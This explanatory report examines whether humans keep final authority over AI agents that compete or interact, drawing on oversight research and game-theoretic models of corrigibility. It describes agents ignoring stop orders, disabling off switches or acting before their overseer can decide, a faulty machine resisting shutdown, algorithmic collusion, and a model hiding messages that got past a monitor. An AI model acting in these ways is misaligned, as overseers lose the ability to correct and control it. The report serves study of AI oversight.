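# Human control over AI agents that compete and interact with other agents

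## What it means to keep final authority over an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. If someone wants a flight to Lisbon, a chatbot lists suggestions, while an agent can compare fares, pay, and rebook when the airline cancels.

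An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *overseer* is the human who watches it and may overrule it. A freelancer who uses an AI booking agent is both. When a large company uses an agent, the company is the principal, and the overseer is an employee who has other work to do and answers to a boss about sales.

Whoever delegates to an AI agent usually expects to keep final authority over it, but other agents complicate this. In a *multi-agent setting*, the result of one agent's actions depends on what other agents do. In a *competitive setting*, such as a market or a negotiation, one principal's gain is also at least partly another's loss. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found none that deliberately connected agents across several business functions. But different employees' agents can already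 encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents have begun to use firms' customer services.

### Approval, monitoring and review

People supervise agents in several ways, and the differences matter more than the common phrase "human in the loop" suggests. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify these ways by what the human's contribution causes. If a person must approve every action, the agent acts only when she does so. If she monitors the agent and can intervene, it carries on unless she stops it. An older scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind. What happens when the human falls asleep supports their view, because an agent that needs approval can't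 act, while a monitored agent continues.

Review afterwards is weaker than either. An overseer who reads the logs every Friday can change how the agent behaves next week, but can't undo what it did last week. Review differs from monitoring because the overseer can no longer prevent the action, not because more time has passed. If a firm holds a day's decisions in a queue until someone has looked at them, that person can still prevent any of them.

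Baum and Laux also argue that approval given as a matter of routine is not oversight, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) repeats this view. This is partly true by definition, since they reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to reduce risks substantially. Even when people approve actions carelessly, requiring their approval is useful because it limits the agent to human speed. In a competitive setting, that limit is also why firms would like to remove the requirement.

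Even a careful person can struggle to keep final authority over an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of letters and appointments an hour. If she approves each one, she is doing the job herself, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she misses the commitments that matter to her, such as who may hear about unpublished work. The paper proposes setting limits beforehand, including when the agent must hand a matter back, and revising them after each round, as a complement to monitoring rather than a substitute. Such limits work best where the principal can foresee what the agent will encounter, which is hard when rivals adapt.

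### Four conditions, and a price war

None of these arrangements alone settles who has the last word. Here, an overseer has *final authority* over an agent when four conditions hold: she learns what the agent is doing while there is still time to change it; her order takes effect; she is willing to accept the downsides of using her power; and her order affects the consequences of what the agent did as well as the agent itself. This is a working definition, not a standard term, and lawmakers have their own definitions of oversight.

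A hypothetical example shows how each condition can fail while the others hold. An online retailer buys kettles at £20 and sells them at £30. An agent sets its prices with the goal of holding market share, and three rivals use agents too. At 5 p.m. one day, a rival's agent starts cutting its price, the others follow, and from then on the lowest price in the market drops by 1 per cent every ten minutes. After 41 cuts, shortly before midnight, everyone is selling kettles below cost. The retailer's pricing manager reads the overnight report at 9 a.m., after 96 cuts, when a kettle sells for about £11.40. She had the right to step in, but no opportunity to do so until she read the report. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that failures among agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and that procedures that assume a human pace become overwhelmed.

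An alarm would fix that. Suppose one rings at £22, soon after ten in the evening, and the manager messages the agent to stop cutting the price, but the price keeps falling. Perhaps the model gives more weight to the market-share goal than to her message, or perhaps the agent has passed the job to a second agent that never received it. Her message was a *stop order*, which works only if the agent complies. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An *enforced stop*, in which the firm's engineers cut the agent's access to the price list, works whether or not the agent complies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button.

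Suppose the manager now has an enforced stop that works. At £22 the firm still earns £2 on each of 500 kettles a day, or £1,000. If she takes the agent offline and the price returns to £30, most shoppers go elsewhere; say she sells 50 and earns £500. Stopping therefore halves the day's profit on kettles, while the losses from not stopping lie in the future and might never come if a rival gives way first. So she waits, and her three counterparts wait for the same reasons. Nobody could have discovered this weakness by inspecting the retailer's agent, because how much the firm loses by stopping depends on what its rivals do.

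The manager seems to have kept her authority on that single evening, since she weighed the costs and made the decision herself. But if rivals make stopping the agent ruinous every time, she has little real authority over the decision. The line between these cases is vague even under the working definition, because "a cost she will accept" depends partly on her nerve. Two managers with identical software could therefore differ in how much final authority they have.

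Finally, suppose she does stop the agent at once, whatever the cost. The other three agents still react to one another, and the market price keeps sinking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a harmless case from 2011 in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Either seller could have broken that loop by withdrawing their bot, but withdrawing one of four agents leaves three to keep the loop going.

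Whether anyone can control all the agents in a system depends on who governs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation controls every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no common authority. If the four retailers sell through one marketplace, its operator might be able to freeze all four prices, but on the open web the manager has no such operator to contact.

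### The right to decide

Through all of this, the manager keeps her right to overrule the agent. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish this formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A boss with too much to read and too little time tends to go along with the subordinate who knows the case, so overload and urgency help determine how much real authority the subordinate has. More real authority encourages the subordinate's initiative but reduces the boss's control.

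Aghion and Tirole's account closely fits a manager who has thousands of prices to oversee and ten minutes between changes, with two reservations. First, they wrote about people. Economic models of delegation usually assume a subordinate with interests of its own, which the principal manages through incentives. Baum and colleagues argue that this assumption does not carry over to AI agents, and they would speak instead of faulty or drifting dispositions. Second, a manager can control a decision without controlling events. If she stops her own agent in the middle of a four-way price war, she has made a real decision, but it has little effect. *Effective authority* here means that the overseer's decision changes what happens.

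The account by Sterz and colleagues is the closest to the four conditions. They consider an overseer effective if she has causal power over the system and its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power covers much of what it takes for an order to work and to reach the consequences, and both lists include knowledge. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer's own mind. For example, watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so boring that no normal person could keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues do not separately list what an overseer loses by intervening. An alert and well-meaning manager with a working button can satisfy their conditions and still not press the button because her rivals will not pause, so this report treats being able to intervene without losing too much as a separate condition.

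### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have mostly discussed these matters under the name *meaningful human control*. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* traces the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons, which made clear that having a person in the process guarantees little if the machine works far faster than the person can. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) made the idea more specific by setting out two necessary conditions for such control.

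One requirement, called *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the reasons or the facts had been different, it would have behaved differently. A well-known image classifier failed to do this. It reliably told wolves from huskies, but by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

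The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The same person must understand all of this. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think responsibility for its use lies with the commander, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

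Neither condition requires a stop button or a human nearby when the system acts, so meaningful human control differs from final authority. A pricing agent that stopped cutting prices as soon as further cuts ran against its owner's reasons would satisfy tracking even with nobody watching. An agent that pursues market share to the point of ruin, but stops as soon as its overseer tells it to, fails tracking while leaving the overseer's authority intact. Final authority is the narrower concept, and it matters most when tracking has failed.

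Baum and colleagues distinguish between reasons close to an action (undercut this rival now) and more distant ones (keep the firm solvent), which describes the kettle case well. An agent can respond perfectly to the close reasons and miss the distant ones altogether, like a self-driving car that brakes and merges flawlessly while hurrying a passenger who wanted a slow, safe trip.

Better tracking would help the retailer, but it would not rule out price wars. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that serve their principals faithfully can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Each of the four owners might prefer a price war to a retreat that would profit only the others, and agents that served them faithfully would then fight one.

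### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how much the agents' goals overlap and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. In one of the survey's own experiments, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on the driving conventions of different countries. One learned to pull right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to pull left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers built in the clash on purpose, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. The overseer's first difficulty is detecting the fault, because each driver would pass a test on its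 own and the fault appears only when the two meet. Stopping the agents is comparatively easy, since neither benefits from the blocked road, but a halted car may still be in the ambulance's way.

The survey uses *conflict* broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals where an alternative would leave at least one party better off and none worse off. One of its examples is GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Of 15 models from 2024 or earlier, even the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. An overseer may see what is happening here but have no good way to stop it. If her agent leaves fish in the lake, the other agents take them, and the lake may still collapse because she controls only her own agent. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as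 models improve, but they do not expect the same of conflict, since more capable agents may pursue opposed interests more effectively.

The price war over kettles is a conflict among the four sellers, but once shoppers are considered too, it looks like normal competition, at least until prices fall below cost. The sellers' agents could end the war by learning not to undercut one another, but that would be the third kind of failure.

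*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and the survey cites research that found margins up by 28 per cent where two stations shared a local market. These algorithms were much simpler than current agents, and they could have colluded without being told to. Collusion is hard for an overseer to notice because the agent is running and profits are up. Agents that communicate can make it even harder to detect. In another study cited in the survey, researchers had GPT-4 hide messages to a second model in ordinary text, and the messages got past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time. Even an overseer who notices collusion has a reason to do nothing. The station owner can stop the algorithm but earns more by letting it run, and the drivers who pay the higher margin have no way to stop it.

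## Game theory: why agents that defer to a human alone may not defer in a group

Whether an agent obeys a stop order can depend on whether obeying serves its goal. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when it does. The results are fairly encouraging for one agent and one human, but they get worse when a second agent joins, even if both agents serve the same person and pursue the same goal. In these models, saying that an agent "prefers" an option means only that the agent estimates that option to have the higher expected value.

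### The off-switch game

A robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot is considering a single action. It aims to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know the action's value to her, U, which is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can *act* without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself *off*, which yields 0. Or it can *wait*, which means telling her what it would like to do and letting her either allow the action, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0.

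Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting yields 2 on average and switching off yields 0. If the human knows which is true and always chooses well, waiting for her decision yields 6 on average, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The difference of 4 between waiting and acting is the harm the robot expects her to prevent.

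Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human like this, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that both help and harm are possible. This holds even for a robot that is 99 per cent sure it is right. Waiting is like getting free and accurate information, which can't leave a decision-maker worse off on average.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's choice depends on U. The robot learns nothing by asking if it already knows U or if the human decides by tossing a coin. In the example, waiting for a human who tosses a coin gives the robot 1 on average, half of what it gets by acting.

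### A human who makes mistakes

Real overseers fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model their errors with a parameter, β. The human lets an action worth U proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). At β = 1, she approves an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time, an action worth 1 about 73 per cent, and a harmful action worth −1 about 27 per cent, so most of her mistakes occur when little is at stake. As β approaches zero she becomes faultless, and as it grows her decisions get closer to a coin toss. Their example of a high β is a toddler being driven to preschool by a driverless car, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

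The robot therefore has to weigh its own doubt against hers. If its belief about U is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an exact line separates waiting from not waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that the robot does at least as well by waiting if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

When the robot's uncertainty σ and the human's error β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. The robot waits if its best estimate is 0.4, acts if it is 0.6, and switches itself off without asking if it is −0.6. Doubling σ raises the limit to 2, while doubling β instead lowers it to 0.25.

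By waiting instead of acting, the robot avoids the harm of bad actions that the human blocks, but loses the benefit of good actions that she blocks by mistake. In their proof, Agrawal and colleagues write the net gain from waiting as a negative number multiplied by an average over a new bell curve, centred at μ − σ²/2β. The function they average is odd, meaning that its value at −x cancels its value at x. If the new curve is centred at zero, the average is therefore zero and the robot is indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting is better if the centre is above zero, and waiting is better if it is below. A mirror-image argument covers negative μ, with switching off in place of acting.

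Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot does most for its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more likely to ask the user but worse at choosing an action worth asking about, and this loss is greater when there are more possible actions. They also note that the human is the only source of information about U in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn U from that source, and then decide for itself.

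### Adding a second agent

Agrawal and colleagues model a game with two agents and one human. Both agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off, and the human then decides for any agent that waited. An agent is *individually corrigible* if it would wait when the other agent is off, which is the same situation as in the original single-agent game.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The agents are *group corrigible* if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. The definition counts only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

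Whether a group meets the standard depends on how the agents' actions combine. Let u₁ be the value if only agent 1 acts and u₂ the value if only agent 2 acts. A *composition function*, f(u₁, u₂), gives the value if both act. If two advertising campaigns reach separate customers, their values add up. The campaigns might instead strengthen each other or compete for one budget.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the values of two agents' actions add together and each agent is individually corrigible, it is an equilibrium for both to wait for the human. If each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, this is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. With additive values, the human's decision about one action does not affect her decision about the other. Agent 2's choice therefore adds the same amount to each of agent 1's three options and leaves their order unchanged. The proof extends to any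 number of agents, and it holds even if the agents disagree or their beliefs are not bell-shaped.

For other composition functions, an agent has to consider what its action adds to the other agent's action. If agent 2 will act anyway, agent 1's action changes the outcome from u₂ to f(u₁, u₂), a contribution of z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂. Under the *marginal contribution principle*, agent 1 will then wait exactly when a lone agent would wait before taking an action worth z. For Gaussian beliefs, the inequality above still applies, using the mean and variance of z.

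Suppose two campaigns reinforce each other, so that running both brings an extra 0.15. Agent 1 estimates its own campaign at 0.4, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Alone, it waits for the human, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if agent 2 acts without waiting, agent 1's campaign contributes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so agent 1 acts too, although neither the human's reliability nor agent 1's uncertainty has changed. If agent 2 has the same estimate of its own campaign, it reasons the same way, so both acting is stable even though the agents agree about everything.

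Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from additivity breaks the guarantee, but a small departure does little damage. A bonus of 0.15 changes the behaviour only of deferential agents with estimates between 0.35 and 0.5. An agent at 0.2 would keep waiting with a bonus of up to 0.3. Interaction can also make an agent more deferential. If the campaigns got in each other's way and running both lowered their combined value by 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.6 would act when alone but wait when the other acted. Agrawal and colleagues report failures with many composition functions, including maxima and minima, and conclude that such failures are the norm. They show plots for only one of these functions, a weighted average, and their results don't establish how often real agents' actions combine in any of these ways.

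### Two campaigns and one budget

The paper's main example uses that weighted average. A marketing manager oversees two agents, each responsible for one proposed advertising campaign. An agent can bypass her kill switch and launch its campaign, ask her whether to launch, or scrap the campaign for good. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second gets 60 per cent, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The manager knows the true profits but makes errors at β = 1. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 for both estimates, and each knows what the other believes.

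In each cell of the table below, the first number is the profit agent 1 expects the firm to make, and the second is the profit agent 2 expects the same firm to make. The numbers differ only because the agents' estimates differ.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
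| **Agent 1 off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting, 0.48 from acting and 0 from switching off, so it waits. The same numbers hold for agent 2 when agent 1 is off. Both agents are therefore individually corrigible, although 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5.

Suppose both agents intend to wait, with agent 1 expecting a payoff of 0.39 and agent 2 expecting 0.40. Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff to 0.41 by launching. If it does, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches as well. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would give it −0.18. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice, and no other cell in the table has that property. Both launching is therefore the only pure equilibrium, although by their own estimates both agents would do better if both waited.

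Once campaign 2 is certain to run, the manager can only choose between running it alone and running both. Agent 1 expects campaign 2 to lose money, so it wants at least 40 per cent of the budget to go elsewhere. Launching campaign 1 guarantees this, while asking the manager leaves a chance that she will mistakenly choose campaign 2 alone. Agent 2 reasons the same way about campaign 1.

The marginal contribution principle leads to the same result. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 contributes z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which agent 1 believes has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is 0.32/2 = 0.16, and the mean is well above it, so agent 1 does not wait. Sharing a budget has reduced its expected contribution a little and its uncertainty a lot, so the benefit of the manager's judgement no longer outweighs the risk that she makes a mistake. Agent 2 does not wait either, because its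 mean is 0.576 and its limit is 0.36.

The example works for a range of numbers, even though 0.48 is close to 0.5. If each agent expected its own campaign to earn 0.35 and the other's to lose 0.35, each would still do best to launch if the other launched. This holds until the estimates shrink to 0.3 and −0.3. For some milder disagreements, the paper's plots show two stable outcomes, one where both agents wait and one where both act.

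Pre-emption disappears if any one of several features changes. If the manager made no mistakes, β would be zero, and both agents could safely wait whatever they believed. If each campaign had its own budget, the values would be additive and the theorem would apply. If agent 2 came to share agent 1's estimates, both agents would use the first number in each cell, and in the only stable pair of choices, agent 1 would wait and agent 2 would scrap its own campaign. Agent 2 would still fail the strict definition because it didn't ask first, but neither agent would launch a campaign without asking the manager.

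### What the model leaves out

Both advertising agents pursue the same firm's profit and answer to the same manager. The pre-emption in this example therefore comes from differing beliefs, whereas the price war over kettles involves rivalry between principals. Agrawal and colleagues expect settings with several principals to be harder still, which is plausible, but they have not proved it.

In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe a case closer to rivalry, in which two nations' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each side gets 6 if both systems wait for their humans and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs as an illustration and place the case outside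 their formal framework. Still, it suggests a different remedy, since each nation would need only a credible assurance that the other will wait. In the advertising firm, a promise would not be enough, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it.

In the model, the agents also move simultaneously and cannot communicate. In practice, one agent often sees another's move before choosing its own, and many agents can communicate. Agrawal and colleagues think that moving first might let an agent signal that it is willing to wait. They also think that communication might help agents coordinate on waiting, though it might also let them mislead each other.

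The agents' beliefs are also fixed, which is odd in this example. Each agent knows that the other expects its campaign to fail, but doesn't change its own estimate. Two human marketers would probably ask each other why they disagreed. If the answers brought both agents' estimates close to zero, both would wait.

The model, however, assumes that the human knows the true profit of every option and can take as long as she likes to decide. The kettle retailer's pricing manager had neither advantage.

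### A defender that can ask for help

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes a game in which one agent defends a computer network against another agent that has interests of its own. Each agent has two possible moves, but the defender can also defer to a human, who sees the attacker's move and then chooses the defender's reply. The human picks the better reply with probability p. The attacker doesn't know that the human exists, and the defender is unsure of the payoffs.

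In the paper's model, the defender asks the human when asking is worth more than either of its own two moves. Suppose that one reply would save 10 and the other nothing, and that the defender is 70 per cent sure which is which. Acting on its best guess saves 7 on average. Asking saves 10p on average, where p is the probability, in the defender's view, that the human is right, so the defender asks only if p is more than 70 per cent.

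Three corollaries show how the defender's incentive to ask depends on the human's reliability. If the human is always right, any real doubt about the relevant payoffs gives the defender a reason to ask. If she answers at random, asking is never better than acting alone. If she always picks the worse reply, the defender never asks. Dable-Heath and colleagues extend the result for a human who is always right to any number of moves and attackers. With less reliable humans, they expect the defender to be less willing to ask in larger problems, because it learns less from their answers.

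So an agent can still defer to its human when there is an adversary. But in this game, the human sees the attacker's move before her own agent commits to one, and she loses nothing by taking time to decide. Those conditions are the least likely to hold in a real attack or a fast market.

The same paper models two agents that are overseen by one human and unsure whether their interests conflict. When each agent's best move does not depend on the other's, the agents defer more to a more reliable human. When they may be in a contest like rock-paper-scissors, an agent sometimes becomes less willing to defer as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and give no general explanation.

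It would be risky to rely heavily on this result. In the contest in the model, the two agents' payoffs always add up to 5. But if both agents ask a perfectly reliable human, the model gives each its best payoff, 4, for a total of 8. No outcome has that total, and a single human couldn't produce one because she can't decide in favour of both rivals at once.

### When the agent is wrong about its goal

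So far the agents have been unsure of the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when this assumption is false. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine works out what a human values from what she does.)

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows the fact that determines which. The machine has the correct odds, but in one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes it calculate 54 instead of −50. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. If the human then orders it to shut down, it carries on, because it calculates that shutting down is worse in both cases.

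The faulty machine is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but it considers no possibility in which the human would be right to stop it, so it learns nothing useful from her order. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases, and the average loss of 2.5 is more than the human can expect to gain from all the other cases combined.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that ignores her, which gains her 0.9 on average. But a machine that can avoid the situation in which the switch works will do so. Programmers could also compensate the machine, in its own scoring, for what it loses by shutting down. Carey shows that this fails too if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain. He recommends a small module that can override the rest of the system. It should be simple enough for someone to verify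 its code, and the system should have some slight reason to keep it.

Such a module is close to an enforced stop, and it would work in the advertising firm. If neither agent could launch without the manager's approval, each could only wait or scrap its campaign, and at the values in the table both would wait. They would still have a reason to look for a way around the restriction.

Carey wrote about a single machine, but his objection is stronger for a group, because each agent also needs accurate beliefs about the others' actions and how those actions combine with its own. In the reinforcing campaigns example, an agent that wrongly believed in a bonus of 0.15 would stop waiting, just as it would if the bonus were real.

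### Ranking deference above the task

One reply is to make deference a goal in itself instead of relying on the agent's doubts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that scores its options on five values, listed here from most to least weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

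The weights, α₁ to α₅, are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. If the task is never worth more than B or less than −B, the main condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

An agent that waits instead of acting gains 2α₁ in deference and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task combined. The gain is therefore sure to exceed the loss if α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. Nayebi proves that under this condition and two similar ones on the lower weights, the agent always waits when it can in a single decision. The human's error rate doesn't matter, because the agent no longer waits to get her information.

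This ranking seems to hold in the advertising example, although Nayebi's proofs cover one assistant and any sub-agents it creates, so applying them to two separate agents is an extrapolation. In the table, neither agent gains more than 0.08 by acting instead of waiting, which is agent 1's gain when it moves from −0.18 to −0.10. Under Nayebi's weights, the loss in deference is far larger than that, provided the designers cap the value of the task. The cap is needed because a bell curve has no upper limit. Each agent therefore waits whatever the other does, and both waiting becomes the only equilibrium. Agent 2 can't undermine this by acting, because agent 1's deference score depends only on what agent 1 does.

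That answer assumes both agents rank deference first. If only agent 1 does, agent 2 still waits, because it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching. If only agent 2 does, agent 1 launches, and agent 2 keeps waiting for the manager's decision while its forecast for the firm falls from 0.40 to 0.03. A single firm can require the same design for both its agents, but rival firms each choose their own.

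The ranking also has to hold up after training, since in practice an agent would learn approximations of the five values. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and in how well it plans. His bound for tasks with many steps looks similar but is much weaker. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with the agent's discount factor, which is the value it places now on a reward one step later. As Nayebi states these conditions, they can hold only if the discount factor is below one ninth, and such an agent hardly plans ahead. Even with a discount factor of 0.1, the bound for a ten-step task includes a factor of more than a billion. The theorem therefore offers almost no assurance about long tasks, though such agents would not necessarily fail often.

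An inspector also cannot always tell whether the ranking is still in place. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every agent an adversary might have tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

Even if everything works, an agent that always waits for its overseer can act only as fast as she answers. In the kettle market, its price would have stayed above its rivals' whenever she was slow.

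## Why competing firms and states may give up human checks

A firm with a faster rival may feel that it cannot let its agent wait for an overseer. The worry that competition will remove people from decisions rests on the following argument. Checking an agent's work takes time or money, so a firm that keeps the check loses business to a rival that skips it, and bears that loss alone. Every firm therefore drops the check, although all of them would be better off if all had kept it.

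Hammond and colleagues predict the second step. They expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. This is plausible for setting prices, but less so for drafting merger contracts, where clients may be paying for a lawyer's judgement. Any of the steps can fail, and a game with invented numbers shows when they do.

### A game between two firms

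Two firms sell the same service, and AI agents do the work. Each firm decides whether a person will review that work before it reaches customers. If only one firm drops review, it works faster and takes 20 units of profit from the other. Any firm without review expects to lose L from errors that a reviewer would have caught. The table gives one firm's profit.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
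|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 50 | 30 |
| **Firm drops review** | 70 − L | 50 − L |

If its rival keeps review, a firm does better by dropping review when 70 − L is more than 50. If its rival drops review, the firm does better by dropping it too when 50 − L is more than 30. Both conditions hold when L is below 20, so each firm drops review below that level and keeps it above that level, whatever the other does.

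At L = 12, a firm that drops review alone earns 58 instead of 50. Both firms therefore drop it, and each earns 38. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. At L = 25, a firm that dropped review alone would earn 45, so both firms keep it and each earns 50. A trading firm whose software can lose large sums in minutes may well be in that position.

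L includes only the damage that the firm itself pays for. Suppose unreviewed errors cause 30 in damage, and customers or bystanders bear 18 of it. The firm's L is then 12, so it drops review. If a liability rule made the firm pay more than two thirds of the damage, L would rise above 20 and the firm would keep review, provided that victims could prove who had harmed them and the firm had the money to pay.

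Customers can have the same effect if they value review and can tell which firm does it. If dropping review took only 10 in profit from the rival instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 10, and a firm with an L of 12 would keep its reviewers. This protection is weakest where buyers can't judge quality even after buying.

A shared rule can remove the gain from dropping review by fining firms that do so. At L = 12, the fine must exceed 8 if inspectors catch every breach, or 32 if they catch one in four. Both firms have reason to support such a rule, because each earns 12 more when both keep review than when both drop it. A promise by one firm achieves much less, because its rival would still gain 8 by dropping review, and the firm that kept its word would earn 30.

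Firms that compete for years may not need a regulator to make them keep human review. Each can keep review as long as the other does, and drop it for good if the other stops. The firm that stops first gains 8 once and loses 12 in every later period. At L = 12, keeping review pays for any firm that values the next period's profit at 40 per cent or more of this period's. But each firm must be able to tell whether the other still reviews, which is hard because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it looks much like one who checks the work properly.

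### The delegation-verification dilemma

The same conflict can arise among individuals. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who use AI in their work and must decide how carefully to check it. The most demanding of their five strategies is to challenge the AI's answer and accept only what they can justify themselves. They can also refine drafts with the AI over several turns, audit every output before using it, or check only when the stakes are high. The least demanding is to accept its output by default.

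Users switch strategies depending on how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are, and how much effort checking takes. Those who care mainly about how much they produce may come to accept every answer, because fluent, confident answers make errors hard to notice.

Hila then groups the strategies into responsible and delegative use and treats the choice between them as a prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by delegating while others are careful, second best when everyone is careful, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by being careful alone. The two-firm game has the same order whenever L is between 0 and 20. Hila assumes this order instead of deriving it, so the dilemma arises only where the losses from error fall in the right range.

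The model adds a reason why people may stay with delegation after it has stopped working well. The value of delegating when n people do it is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is what each user gains from every other person who works the same way. Beyond some level of adoption, P falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them.

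Suppose that delegated work has a quality of 60 and takes 2 units of effort, while checked work has a quality of 90 and takes 4. Quality per unit of effort is then 30 for delegation and 22.5 for checking. Suppose also that 80 people out of 100 delegate and that r, the gain for each person working the same way, is 0.1. If the quality of delegated work falls to 40, delegation yields only 20 per unit of effort, less than checking. But adding the gain from working like others brings delegation to 20 + 8 = 28 and checking to 22.5 + 2 = 24.5, so nobody switches. Quality would have to fall below 33 before one person acting alone had a reason to return to checking.

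Hila calls this *sociotechnical lock-in* and expects it where users don't discuss their standards and no institution sets rules for them. A lasting minority who enjoy understanding things, or who distrust AI, can prevent it. Employers can also prevent it by requiring workers to show their sources. Small groups can often agree on a standard by talking, since each member does best by matching the others.

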